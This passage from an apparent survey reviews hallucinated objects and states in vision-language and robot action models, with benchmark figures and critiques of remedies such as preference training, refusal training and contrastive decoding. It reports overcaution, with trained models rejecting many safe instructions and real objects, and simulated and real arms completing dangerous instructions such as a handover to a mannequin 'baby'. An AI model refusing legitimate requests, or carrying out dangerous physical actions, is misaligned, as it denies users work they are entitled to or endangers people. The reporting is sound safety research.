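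Habit could explain every reach π0 made when either route was blocked. The two models make the same error for different reasons, so a fix that helps π0.5 use what it has detected may not help π0.

The researchers built such a remedy for π0.5. At each step in generating a movement, the model predicts a velocity v, and their method replaces it with:

v + 5 × v_image − v_direct

Each added term is the change in v that the corresponding route causes. With these terms added, the gripper first closed on the requested object in 52.6% of episodes across all ten Object tasks with swapped objects, up from 22.0%, and the robot completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. Success on LIBERO's original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The method did not help with the barbecue sauce, whose name drew little attention to the right bottle. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers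 chose the factor of 5 using some of the starting positions they later tested.

### Carrying an object that was never grasped

A policy can also act on a false object after a failed grasp. Suppose the robot closes its gripper beside the kettle, lifts nothing, carries nothing to the cupboard and opens its gripper over the shelf. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call this state hallucination, in which a VLA continues as though it had achieved a physical state that it has not. They distinguish three types:

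- Grasp: the gripper closes in free space without touching the target. A grasp that touches the object and slips does not count.
- Transport: after a failed grasp, the closed gripper moves towards the destination without the object.
- Place: the gripper opens at the destination with nothing in it.

The table shows the share of simulated attempts with at least one such event. OpenVLA performed three LIBERO tasks with altered lighting or backgrounds, and π0.5 performed six tasks in simulated kitchens.

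| | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any state hallucination | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Grasp | 70.0% | 39.0% |
| Transport | 38.0% | 7.6% |
| Place | 16.0% | 1.9% |

The 70% and 40% figures mostly reflect the first type. When a gripper closes a centimetre short of a kettle, the cause may be an ordinary error in estimating distance. Continuing the task without the object is clearer evidence that the policy acts on a false state, and it was much rarer, especially for π0.5. In 10% of all attempts, OpenVLA had a state hallucination but still completed the task.

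Imitation could produce this behaviour in much the same way as a scene shortcut. If lifting always follows closing the gripper in the demonstrations, a policy can learn the sequence without checking whether the gripper holds anything. Lee and colleagues do not test this explanation. They found that attention to the gripper and the target was weaker in attempts that failed with a hallucination, and that some internal features became active around the errors. These features could be a cause of the errors or a by-product, but the errors became less common when OpenVLA and π0.5 were retrained to suppress them and strengthen features linked to success.

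### Movements that are physically impossible

*Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) defines an action hallucination as a movement that breaks physical constraints, such as one that would take the arm through a solid object or bend a joint beyond its limit. Closing a gripper where there is no object is physically possible, so under the paper's definitions it counts only as a plan hallucination, a broader category that includes possible movements that do not achieve the goal.

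Many VLAs generate a movement by starting from random noise and transforming it smoothly into an action, which can cause action hallucinations. Suppose a robot can pass a kitchen island on the left or on the right, and its policy turns a single noise value into a heading, where −1 is left, +1 is right and 0 is straight into the island. If some noise values give −1 and others give +1, and the heading changes continuously with the noise, some value in between must give 0. Soh and Lim prove a general version of this result. They also derive a minimum probability for such invalid movements. This minimum grows as the gap between the safe options widens and as the output varies more slowly with the noise.

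The policy can avoid the problem by always going left, which gives up a valid option, or by choosing a side before it generates the movement. Soh and Lim identify two further causes. Tasks that involve contact may leave very little room for error, and long tasks give errors more chances to accumulate. Their main proofs assume the policy has perfect information about the scene, so removing a co-occurrence prior or improving the camera would not prevent these errors.

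### When a learned routine becomes dangerous

Grasping at an empty spot usually just wastes time, but a robot that makes the same movement when something else is there could injure someone. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines this with pairs of simulated scenes that require the same skill. In one pair, the robot inserts an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. In another, it hands a baby a harmless object or a dangerous one.

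They trained four VLAs on demonstrations of safe tasks only, then tested them on ten such pairs. They counted how often a robot completed the task and how often it reached a critical point, where completion was imminent, such as the space just around the socket. The table shows averages calculated from the published results for each task.

| Model | Completed, safe | Completed, unsafe | Critical point, safe | Critical point, unsafe |
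|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 14% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 53% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 68% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 66% | 61% |

The models completed the unsafe tasks almost as often as the safe ones, and training that raised success on the safe tasks also raised it on the unsafe ones. OpenVLA-OFT caused the least simulated harm, but mainly because it rarely completed any task. Many of the robots that reached the critical point did not finish. Caution could explain this, but an empty gripper can also reach that point, so some of these cases may be state hallucinations, in which the robot missed the fork and went to the socket without it.

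HazardArena's pairs do not isolate a scene shortcut, because the instruction changes along with the object. A robot told to put a fork in a socket is following a dangerous order, whereas a shortcut would be dangerous when the order is safe but the scene has changed. When the alphabet soup stood in the salad dressing's place, the arm picked up the soup, so a robot asked to give a child a toy might pick up a knife left where the toy usually lies. HazardArena has the objects needed to test for this, but its pairs do not include such a test.

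Two remedies reduced the unsafe completions. In one, the researchers added automatically generated demonstrations in which the robot receives an unsafe instruction, approaches and then returns to its starting position. This cut π0's unsafe completions from 33% to 4%, while safe completions stayed at 36%. The remaining failures were concentrated in pairs whose members closely resemble each other, such as those about handing objects to a baby.

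The other remedy was a VLM that judged each task and could stop the robot before the critical point. Given the image and the instruction, Qwen3-VL-32B caught 83% of the hazards and raised false alarms in 14% of the safe scenes. Given the image alone, it caught 24% of the hazards, so it relied heavily on the instruction. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had recognized few of the compliant construction photographs as compliant, flagged every scene as unsafe when given the image alone.

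### Evidence from real robots

*LIBERO-PRO* and Zhang and colleagues got their results on removed and relocated objects in simulation. The results show that the policies go to the wrong place, but the damage in a real kitchen would depend on the arm's speed and force and on what it hit.

There is some evidence of state hallucination on a real arm. Lee and colleagues ran 50 attempts with OpenVLA and π0.5 on a Franka Research 3, a common research arm. After they retrained the policies, the share of attempts that failed with a state hallucination fell by an average of 22 percentage points, so it must have averaged at least 22% before. The researchers had trained these policies for particular tasks, and the rate on other robots could be quite different.

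Chen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a physical robot will carry out dangerous routines. They ran π0 on a Franka Panda arm with five kinds of unsafe instruction, 100 times each. After training on safe tasks alone, the robot completed the unsafe action in 198 of the 500 trials (39.6%), compared with 46.0% for the safe versions. It completed the unsafe handover to the "baby" in 82 trials and mixed the cleaning products in 17. After the refusal training, it completed unsafe actions in an average of 0.4% of trials.

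The robot harmed nobody in these trials. The baby was a soft mannequin, the power strip was disconnected from the mains, the cigarette was unlit, and a supervisor stood by with an emergency stop. The trials show that a real arm will carry out the whole dangerous movement. With the baby, it did so in 89 of 100 trials, almost as reliably as it carried out the safe movement.

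## Training models to report what is visible

Researchers have tried to reduce these errors by changing a model's training data, the answers that its training favours, or the way a policy learns movements. The results are easy to misread because a model that has learned to answer "no" more often will report fewer false objects, even if it is no better at telling whether a kettle is present. An improvement may also depend on scenes and object pairs that appeared in training, and better answers to questions do not guarantee that a robot will move differently.

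### Rebalancing the object pairs

The most direct approach is to change which objects appear together in the training data. Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, did this by swapping objects in the captions, so that "a person is playing with a dog" became "a fork is playing with a dog". They argued that more pictures would not help, because new pictures of the same world contain the same pairs.

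The picture did not change, so the new caption was false. To keep the training consistent, they gave the captioning model a list of the picture's objects as an extra input and made the same swap in the list. They compared three rules for choosing the new object:

- Uniform: every object has the same chance.
- Inverse: an object's chance falls as its share of the other object's companions rises. If kettles make up 20% of a stove's companions and surfboards 0.5%, the rule picks a surfboard 40 times as often as a kettle.
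- Updating: this is the inverse rule, but the counts change after every swap, so that rare pairs do not become too common in turn.

The table shows the share of captions that mention at least one absent object, for two captioning models.

| Training | UpDown | AoA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| With the object list | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| With the list and swaps (updating rule) | 5.9% | 6.2% |

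Most of the improvement came from the object list, which an object detector supplied during the test. The swaps added 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points to the improvement, but some of that may come from extra training, because these versions were existing models trained further. When a correct list replaced the detector's, the rate fell to about 2% to 3%, so the detector's mistakes probably caused many of the remaining errors.

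The test photographs came from COCO, like the training ones, so most objects appeared with the things usually found near them. Photographs of unusual scenes would have tested the swaps better.

### What a model would lose without its prior

If every pair became equally common, a model could no longer learn that kitchens tend to have kettles. That would prevent some hallucinations but also make hidden and blurred objects harder to recognise.

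Suppose 70 of 100 kitchens have a kettle and the camera's view is badly blurred. A kettle-like shape appears in 60% of the kitchens with a kettle and 40% of those without one. A model with no prior treats presence and absence as equally likely, so it reports a kettle whenever the shape appears. It finds 42 of the 70 kettles, reports 12 false ones, and is right in 60 kitchens. A model that has learned the 70% figure should report a kettle every time, because even among the kitchens where the shape is missing, 28 have a kettle and 18 don't. It is right in 70 kitchens and misses no kettles, but it reports 30 that aren't there.

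If just 20 of 100 kitchens have a kettle, a model that still assumes 70% do is right in 20 of them, a model with no prior in 60, and a model with the correct prior in 80. Deleting the prior is better than keeping a badly wrong one, but worse than having an accurate one. The prior should hardly matter when the view is clear, so it is more sensible to train the model to give clear images more weight and to report uncertainty when the image is poor.

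### Captions with planted errors

Zhou and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained a second VLM to correct its captions. They had GPT-3.5 alter accurate captions by adding objects that were likely to appear alongside the real ones, such as a kettle in a kitchen with a stove. The second model received the image and the altered caption, and learned to reproduce the accurate version.

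They had also found that hallucinated objects tended to come late in a caption and to be words that the model had given a low probability. In both training and use, they replaced such words with a placeholder meaning "I don't know", which the second model had to fill in from the image or delete. An object counted as uncertain if −log p, where p is the word's probability, was above a fixed threshold. This rule can miss errors caused by a strong prior. If "stove" makes "kettle" very likely, a false kettle near the start of the caption gets no placeholder.

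In captioning tests on six open VLMs from 2023, the method reduced hallucinations more than the best earlier method. One measure, CHAIR, does not penalise omissions, so a second model could still score well if it also deleted some mentions of real kettles. The tests did not involve robots.

### Questions whose right answer is "absent"

Later methods train the VLM itself on questions about missing objects. Khayatan and colleagues recreated one of these, Antidote, and applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B. With the best settings they found, the model rejected 81.8% of false presuppositions, such as a question about the logo on an absent cap, up from 5.9% before training. But when simply asked whether a plausible but absent object was present, the model wrongly said yes slightly more often than before, and its accuracy fell from 58.5% to 53.9%.

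*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also found that such training transfers poorly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on 12,000 examples from LRV-Instruction, a collection that teaches models to reject false questions about valid images. After this training, its rate of unsupported answers to valid questions about invalid images, which it should have declined to answer, rose from 44.7% to 73.9%. The paper's own training reduced the rate to 6.1%.

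Two of the paper's other trained versions declined a fifth of the valid images. A version trained without counterfactual images declined almost none, but its refusal questions also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the images.

### Pairing a grounded answer with a hallucinated one

HalluVL-DPO, the method that Khayatan and colleagues developed, uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). This trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The researchers built the pairs in five steps:

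1. GPT5-mini turned a caption into a prompt for an image generator and listed plausible objects to leave out.
2. The generator made the picture with instructions to exclude those objects, and an object detector checked the result. This produced about 27,400 usable images.
3. GPT5-mini wrote questions, some of which presupposed an absent object, such as one about the colour of a missing kettle.
4. The VLM that was to be trained answered each question with and without a hint. Told that there was no kettle, it gave a grounded answer, while its answer without the hint might describe one. For objects that were present, a false hint produced the bad answer.
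5. The researchers kept the pair if the two answers differed enough.

For open descriptions, hints produced pairs of unequal length. Qwen2-VL-7B's preferred descriptions averaged 95 tokens and its rejected ones 185, so training on these pairs alone shortened its captions by more than 70%. The researchers therefore added pairs of similar length, some made by inserting a false sentence into an existing description.

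With the symbols slightly simplified, the training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = −w × log σ(β × (r_g − r_h))

The term r_g is the logarithm of the ratio between the grounded answer's current probability and its probability under the original model, and r_h is the same quantity for the hallucinated answer. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start of training, r_g and r_h are both zero, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69w. If r_g rises to 2 and r_h falls to −3, σ rises to 0.62 and the loss drops to 0.47w.

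The weight w depends on how informative the pair is. GPT5-mini gave a pair a weight of 1 if the answers meant nearly the same thing, 2 if they mentioned the same objects with different details, and 3 if one mentioned an object that the other did not. The researchers then divided each weight by the average weight for that type of question.

The table shows accuracy on HalluScope, averaged over its two subsets.

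| Model | Present | Random absent | Plausible absent | Presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9% | 89.2% | 58.5% | 5.9% |
| with HalluVL-DPO, unweighted | 87.4% | 94.0% | 76.5% | 83.5% |
| with HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 84.3% | 95.2% | 81.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3% | 96.6% | 85.3% | 58.0% |
| with HalluVL-DPO, unweighted | 93.4% | 96.1% | 83.3% | 80.4% |
| with HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 92.0% | 96.4% | 84.8% | 82.8% |

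Both models became much better at rejecting false presuppositions, but only LLaVA improved on plausible absent objects, by 23 points.

LLaVA's gain on plausible absent objects is probably little more than a shift towards answering "no", because its recognition of present objects fell by more than 10 points. If its scores for present and absent objects follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold for "yes" until the original model recognised 84.3% of present objects would have raised its accuracy on plausible absent ones to about 80%. The weighted training reached 81.3%. The same calculation gives 76% for the unweighted version, which reached 76.5%. The researchers also trained a version only on pairs with a weight of 3, many of which have "absent" as the right answer. It recognised 74.7% of present objects and correctly answered "no" for 89.0% of plausible absent ones, where a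 shift alone would give 88%. Engineers could get most of this effect by changing the threshold, without any training.

Weighted training made the models better at judging whether an object presupposed by a question was present, not just more likely to reject the premise. CP-Bench, an existing test, has 750 questions about absent objects and 750 about present ones. A model that always accepted the premise, or always rejected it, would average 50% over the two groups. After weighted training, Qwen2-VL's average rose from 53.6% to 72.3% and LLaVA's from 50.3% to 73.0%. But both models also rejected more objects that were present, an error that would often make a household robot refuse to fetch a real kettle. Qwen2-VL denied or declined to describe 30% of the present objects, up from 12%, and LLaVA 28%, up from none.

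The training images were synthetic and the HalluScope images were photographs, so the scenes were new. Khayatan and colleagues did not reserve any object pairs for the test, and they did not test a robot.

### Supervising the safety verdict

GuardianBench is also useful for training because it pairs each image with one safe and one dangerous instruction. A model therefore cannot reduce its training error by learning which scenes look safe.

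Lu and colleagues started from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score covers the whole answer, including the explanation, so it affects the final verdict only indirectly. Their addition, verdict log-odds supervision (VLOS), trains the verdict itself:

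z = log p(Unsafe | x) − log p(Safe | x)

VLOS loss = −[y × log σ(z) + (1 − y) × log(1 − σ(z))]

Here x is the image and instruction, and y is 1 if the instruction is dangerous and 0 if it is safe. If the model gives "Unsafe" a probability of 20% and "Safe" 80%, then z is −1.39 and σ(z) is 0.2. The loss is 1.61 if the instruction is dangerous and 0.22 if it is safe. The researchers multiplied this loss by 0.05 and added it to the GRPO loss.

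The training set had 2,418 examples, and the test set had 606, which form 303 pairs. The baselines included ordinary fine-tuning, with or without written explanations, and a version of Constitutional AI that applies written principles when the model answers, without any training.

| Model and method | Dangerous rejected | Safe approved | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no training | 50.8% | 56.4% | 27.7% |
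| Constitutional AI | 52.8% | 44.9% | 22.4% |
| Fine-tuning with explanations | 99.3% | 26.4% | 26.1% |
| Fine-tuning on verdicts only | 88.1% | 95.4% | 83.5% |
| GRPO | 99.0% | 75.2% | 74.3% |
| GRPO with VLOS | 96.7% | 94.1% | 90.8% |
| Ministral-8B, no training | 11.2% | 93.4% | 10.2% |
| GRPO | 85.5% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| GRPO with VLOS | 92.7% | 98.0% | 90.8% |

Fine-tuning with explanations shifted Qwen toward rejecting instructions in general. It rejected almost every dangerous instruction but also most of the safe ones, and it got fewer pairs right than before. VLOS avoided this and worked on both a model that had been far too permissive and one that had been close to guessing. Training on only dangerous examples or only safe ones gave worse results than GRPO, so the method needs both. Much of the improvement comes from the labels, since fine-tuning on verdicts alone got 83.5% of the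 pairs right. Unlike the VLOS version, however, that model no longer explained its answers.

The test scenes were new, but they came from the same image generator as the training scenes and covered the same kinds of hazard. The models may also have learned patterns in how the dangerous instructions were worded. Language models that saw only the instructions judged nearly all of them harmless, but a model trained on thousands of examples could pick up subtler cues. Training a model on the instructions alone would show how well it can identify the dangerous ones from their wording. Lu and colleagues did not test whether a robot with the improved verdicts behaves more safely.

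### Making a policy depend on its instruction

Most robot recordings lack GuardianBench's useful property, because each scene usually comes with one instruction. Lian and colleagues recommend recording more scenes in which several tasks are possible. LangForce is their method for getting more out of existing recordings. It aims to increase this quantity:

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

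As before, a is the movement, v the images and ℓ the instruction. The quantity is zero if the instruction can already be inferred from the images, and positive if the instruction makes the movement more probable.

The researchers placed 64 learned tokens between the VLM and the movement generator to estimate the two probabilities on the left. Each token in the VLM can draw only on earlier ones, so the learned tokens contain information from the images alone when they come before the instruction, and from both the images and the instruction when they come after it. The movement generator trains on both orders, but the robot uses only the second. Training also includes a term that rewards making the instruction easier to predict from the learned tokens in the first order.

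That last term matches the formula only loosely. In the first order, the tokens come from the images alone, so they cannot add information about the instruction that the images lack. The case for the method therefore rests on its results:

| Test | Standard | LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv (simulation unlike the training recordings) | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| RoboCasa (simulated household tasks) | 47.8% | 52.6% |
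| Real arm, familiar vegetables | 71 of 120 | 97 of 120 |
| Real arm, block of an unseen colour | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

Adding the learned tokens without the new training terms raised the SimplerEnv score only to 57.5%, so most of that gain came from the training terms. On the unseen colour, π0.5 scored 7 of 30, close to LangForce's 9.

These tests measured robot behaviour, some in new scenes, but the requested object was always present. A policy that depends more on its instruction could still reach for the place it has learned to associate with the word "butter", as π0 did in the swapped LIBERO scenes. Removing the object would test whether it does.

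### Unlearning a false grasp

Lee and colleagues targeted a narrower fault, in which a policy carries on as if it held an object that it never grasped. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 4,096 features, with 100 active at a time. They measured each feature's activity in separate regions of the image, such as the gripper and the target, and scored it as follows:

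s = m_HF − ½(m_CS + m_NF)

Each m is the feature's average peak activity in one of three kinds of attempt: failures with a state hallucination (HF), clean successes (CS) and other failures (NF). The researchers combined this score with two others, which favoured features that were more active in HF than in NF and penalised those linked to success. They then retrained the policy to suppress the top five features in hallucinated failures and to strengthen the five most closely linked to success.

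For comparison, they tried gradient ascent, which trains the policy to make the movements in hallucinated failures less likely.

| Method | OpenVLA, hallucination | OpenVLA, success | π0.5, hallucination | π0.5, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 41.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 84.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 4.8% |
| Sparse-feature unlearning | 44.0% | 58.0% | 22.9% | 54.3% |

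Gradient ascent destroyed the robots' skills, perhaps because a failed attempt also contains many correct movements. The sparse-feature method kept 89% of the behaviour that was already correct. On the real arm, successes without any state hallucination rose by an average of 20 points. Grasping less often would also reduce hallucinated grasps, but it would not help a robot complete more tasks.

Lee and colleagues report no comparison with ordinary extra training on successful attempts, which might produce part of the same gain, and no test on tasks left out of the unlearning. The method corrects errors about the gripper's state, and there is no evidence yet that it would remove a co-occurrence prior.

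### Refusing when the object is missing

The policies described so far have no way to decline an instruction. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to reply in words when an instruction names an absent object. They changed the object's name in some of the instructions for nine simulated tasks. If the new object was plausible, such as a safe in the scene with a jar, the policy had to reply that it saw no safe and ask whether the user meant the jar. If the object was absurd, such as an elephant, the policy had to refuse.

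The new policy detected all of the plausible false instructions and 97.8% of the absurd ones. The original policy, which had not been trained to reply, detected none. (The paper gives the improvement in detection as 97.6%, while its abstract in the ACL Anthology gives 58.9%.) On valid instructions, the new policy succeeded 42.7% of the time and the original 38.7%, so the new policy had not simply learned to refuse. It did worse than the original on three of the nine tasks, but with 25 attempts at each, this could be chance.

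The combined score can hide a robot's inability to do a task. The policy never closed the jar, but it scored 50% on that task because it detected every false instruction. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) treats refusals more strictly, counting one as evidence only if the robot can complete a matching valid task and also suppresses the movements of the original task.

A more serious weakness is that Hsieh and colleagues changed the instructions but not the scene. A policy could pass by learning that the word "jar" belongs with the jar scene, without checking for a jar. If someone removed the jar and asked the robot to close it, the robot might still try, like the arm in *LIBERO-PRO* that grasped at the missing salad dressing.

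Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RationalVLA*, trained a robot system on 14,253 faulty instructions, including 1,205 that named an object they had removed from the scene. The others involved such things as wrong colours, impossible movements and dangerous requests. In this system, a VLM sends either a goal or a reject signal to a separate movement policy, and the reject signal stops the arm.

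The simulated tests of RationalVLA used a room with unfamiliar textures and object positions. Each run began with a faulty instruction, followed by valid ones in unfamiliar wording. RationalVLA completed the first valid task in 74.3% of runs, compared with 80.9% when there was no faulty instruction. When GPT-4o, given only a prompt, screened instructions for an ordinary policy, that policy succeeded in 64.3% of runs, compared with 65.2% without faulty instructions. GPT-4o therefore kept faulty instructions from disrupting the next task at least as well as RationalVLA did, and RationalVLA's higher success rate came mostly from understanding the new wording. Yeke and colleagues also got large gains in refusal from a prompt, so refusal training needs to beat a well-written prompt to be worthwhile.

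On a real arm, the researchers asked for a watermelon that was not there and then gave a valid instruction. RationalVLA succeeded in 80% of 20 attempts, and in 70% when the missing object was a cup. It averaged 85% on tasks without a faulty instruction, which suggests that the missing objects caused few failures. RationalVLA's arm had also learned to lift a real watermelon, so if it had simply tied the word to that movement, it would have reached for one that was not there. The GPT-4o combination succeeded in 15% and 5% of attempts, but it completed only 17% of reworded tasks without a faulty instruction, so we can learn little about refusal by comparing the two systems. The RationalVLA results are the most direct evidence that refusal training can stop a robot from acting on an absent object, although they cover only a few objects on one table.

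RationalVLA rejects an instruction based on the current camera view. That may be enough for a small table, but in a home the target object could be behind a cupboard door or in the next room, so in *VLN-NF* agents are expected to explore the area named in the instruction before reporting that the object is not there.

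## Checks that run while the robot is working

Engineers can also correct a model's answers while the robot is working, without changing the model's weights. Some methods change how the model turns its scores into an answer, as gated steering did for the excavator warnings. Others check the answer against another model, another sensor or a person. To reduce errors caused by a co-occurrence prior, a method has to make the model use visual evidence it had underused, or add evidence that the prior has not influenced.

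### Visual contrastive decoding

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, proposed running the model twice, on the real image and on a copy covered in noise. The noise hides the objects, so the second answer should mostly reflect what the model expects. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) then subtracts part of that answer:

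adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the real image − α × score with the degraded image

Suppose a robot uses a model to check whether a kettle is present. The model's margin, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", is 0.4 with the real image (a 60% probability of "yes") and 1.0 with the noisy one (73%). With the usual setting of α = 1, the adjusted margin is 2 × 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the answer changes to "no".

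Bayes' rule shows what this does. In logarithms, the margin for the real image is p + e, where p is the prior and e the evidence from the image. If the noise removes all the evidence, the margin for the degraded image is p, and the adjusted margin is:

(1 + α)(p + e) − αp = p + (1 + α)e

VCD therefore keeps the prior and, with α = 1, counts the image twice. For the dim corner of the worktop, where the odds of a kettle were 7 to 6, VCD gives odds of 7 to 12. A second independent view with the same evidence would give the same result, although the robot has looked only once. This helps a model that gives the image too little weight, but a model that already weighed the image correctly would now answer "no" and be wrong 54% of the time in such kitchens. If the corner is so blurred that e is zero, VCD does not change the odds.

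### When the subtraction backfires

The calculation also assumes that the model falls back on its expectation of a kettle when the image is noisy. If it instead answers "no" because it can recognise nothing in the noise, the subtraction makes "yes" more likely. With a margin of −1.0 for the noisy image, the example gives 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8, and the probability of "yes" rises from 60% to 86%.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found this pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B. On POPE questions with adversarial objects from GQA, another collection of photographs, the model answered "yes" 54.0% of the time with the real images and 41.3% with the noisy ones. VCD raised the rate to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. On the random questions from COCO, the model had answered "yes" too rarely, so the same shift toward "yes" raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%.

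In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined 257 cases in which LLaVA-1.5-7B reported an absent object, and found that VCD moved 96.5% of them further towards "yes". The average shift was 3.3 for these false answers and 3.6 for correct ones, so VCD hardly distinguished between them. Adding the same number to every margin worked better than any of the three contrastive methods they tested, although they chose that number using the test questions.

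They also explain much of the improvement in captions. VCD usually comes with a plausibility constraint, which makes word choice less random by excluding any word less than a tenth as probable as the most likely one. When LLaVA-1.5-7B chose its words at random according to their probabilities, 57.4% of its captions mentioned an absent object, compared with 57.2% for VCD and 50.0% when the model always took the most probable word.

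Other ways of degrading the input may work better. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, replaced yes/no questions with multiple choice, which removes the bias towards "yes". Each of 2,000 questions offers one object from the picture and four absent ones. Two of the absent objects go with the picture's contents, one suits them as little as possible and one is random. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored as follows:

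| Method | What the second run receives | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | A noisy image | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | A misleading instruction | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | The image parts with the least attention | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | The image parts with unusually high attention | 83.1% | 87.2% |

Raising α made VCD worse, because a larger α amplifies the correction without changing its direction. AvisC improved all four models that Chen and colleagues tested, while ICD made two of them worse. These overall scores combine all four kinds of wrong answer, so they do not show how much of the gain concerns objects that suit the scene, and the models are small and old.

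Another method, Visual Evidence Augmentation, uses the model's attention to emphasise relevant parts of the image. Mammen and colleagues tested it on driving questions. Under glare, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on nuScenes by 5.4 percentage points, less than half of the drop the glare had caused. On the same questions with clear images, it lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy by 4.0 points. The results may be mixed partly because emphasising the wrong region would strengthen an error.

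### Contrasting a robot's movements

The same subtraction can target a scene shortcut. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, erased the target object from the camera image and compared the movements a policy would make with and without it. They multiplied the probability of each movement by a correction:

new probability ∝ π(a | o) × [π(a | o) / π(a | ô)]^α

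Here a is the movement, o is the real image and ô is the image without the target. Suppose the kettle has moved to the right, but the policy still assigns a probability of 60% to reaching left and 40% to reaching right. With the kettle erased from the image, it assigns 80% and 20%. With α = 1, the new values are proportional to 0.6²/0.8 = 0.45 and 0.4²/0.2 = 0.80, so the probability of reaching right rises to 64%.

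An object detector found the target in the first frame, and tracking software followed it. Across nine simulated tasks, success rose from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA and from 63.9% to 69.6% for π0. On a real robot, π0's success rate slightly more than doubled. However, all these tests measured success at reaching objects that were present. If the kettle is missing and the detector finds nothing to erase, the two images are identical, so the correction is 1 and the arm still reaches for the empty place. If the detector picks a toaster instead, the method steers the arm towards it.

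*STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is less closely related to this problem. It found that erasing the target changed π0.5's internal state less in the late layers than in the middle ones. Its method carries a running average of earlier changes through the last third of the layers. On the LIBERO-PRO tasks that change the target or goal, π0.5's success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%, so the robot may have gone to the wrong object less often. But when objects had moved, success fell from 9.2% to 7.2%. On a real arm, successes rose from 17 to 19 out of 40 attempts, a difference that could easily be chance. The method added only 3.3% to the delay.

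### 3D-VCD: altering a scene graph

Planners often work from a scene graph instead of a picture. *3D-VCD* (Ogunleye, Abdelrahman and Lourentzou, 2026) applied contrastive decoding to such graphs, which list each object's type, position and size. The main version replaces about 10% of the types with related ones, such as "table" with "desk", and adds random errors of around 5 cm to positions and sizes. The model answers once with the original graph and once with the altered one, and the software combines the two sets of scores using the VCD formula with α = 1.

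They tested it with the model 3D-LLM on 3D-POPE, a version of POPE for three-dimensional rooms. The specificities below are calculated from the published accuracy and sensitivity.

| Absent objects | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.9% → 92.9% | 0.3% → 43% | 50.1% → 68.0% |
| Popular | 99.9% → 92.9% | 0% → 15% | 49.9% → 54.0% |
| Adversarial | 99.9% → 92.6% | 0% → 17% | 49.9% → 54.9% |

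The original model answered "yes" to almost everything, which left much room for improvement. With 3D-VCD, it still falsely reported more than four fifths of the absent objects in the popular and adversarial sets. The similar results for these two sets suggest that most of the remaining errors come from a preference for common objects or for answering "yes", and that co-occurrence adds little.

In this test, the graph already lists the objects in the room. Ordinary software could search that list for "bed", using a table of synonyms, without running the model a second time. 3D-VCD also treats the graph as correct. If a VLM has wrongly added a dishwasher to the graph, the contrast may strengthen the false report, because it amplifies evidence from the graph.

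The researchers compared each modified prompt with its original on HEAL's planning tasks. The next table shows the shares of false objects and false object states in Qwen-14B's goals before and after the method.

| Change to the prompt | False objects | False states |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor | 4.1% → 3.6% | 16.5% → 5.0% |
| Removed object | 3.5% → 4.7% | 10.0% → 7.2% |
| Synonym | 3.9% → 1.0% | 10.0% → 5.7% |
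| Complete mismatch | 53.9% → 1.5% | 5.7% → 7.2% |

The large fall from 53.9% to 1.5% depends on comparing the prompt with a clean original. A working robot receives only one prompt, and if it had the clean original, it could simply use that. The method also raised Llama-3-8B's share of false states under distractors from 9.5% to 12.4%.

Ogunleye and colleagues report that an average query took 2.5 seconds instead of 2. Queries took longer in their separate test of scene size, from 3.8 seconds for simple scenes to 6.7 seconds for scenes with 50 objects. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel more than 3 metres in 6.7 seconds, so this check suits planning better than last-moment corrections.

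### Choosing the most typical description

Another approach is to collect several descriptions of a scene and keep the one that agrees best with the rest. In the driving study by Long and colleagues, software turned each description into a list of 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. It stacked the lists in a matrix M and split this into two parts:

M = R + E

R is a low-rank matrix, so all its rows can be built from a few shared patterns. The software uses the fewest patterns that capture 95% of the variation. E is the remainder. The system selects the description with the smallest remainder, which is the most typical one.

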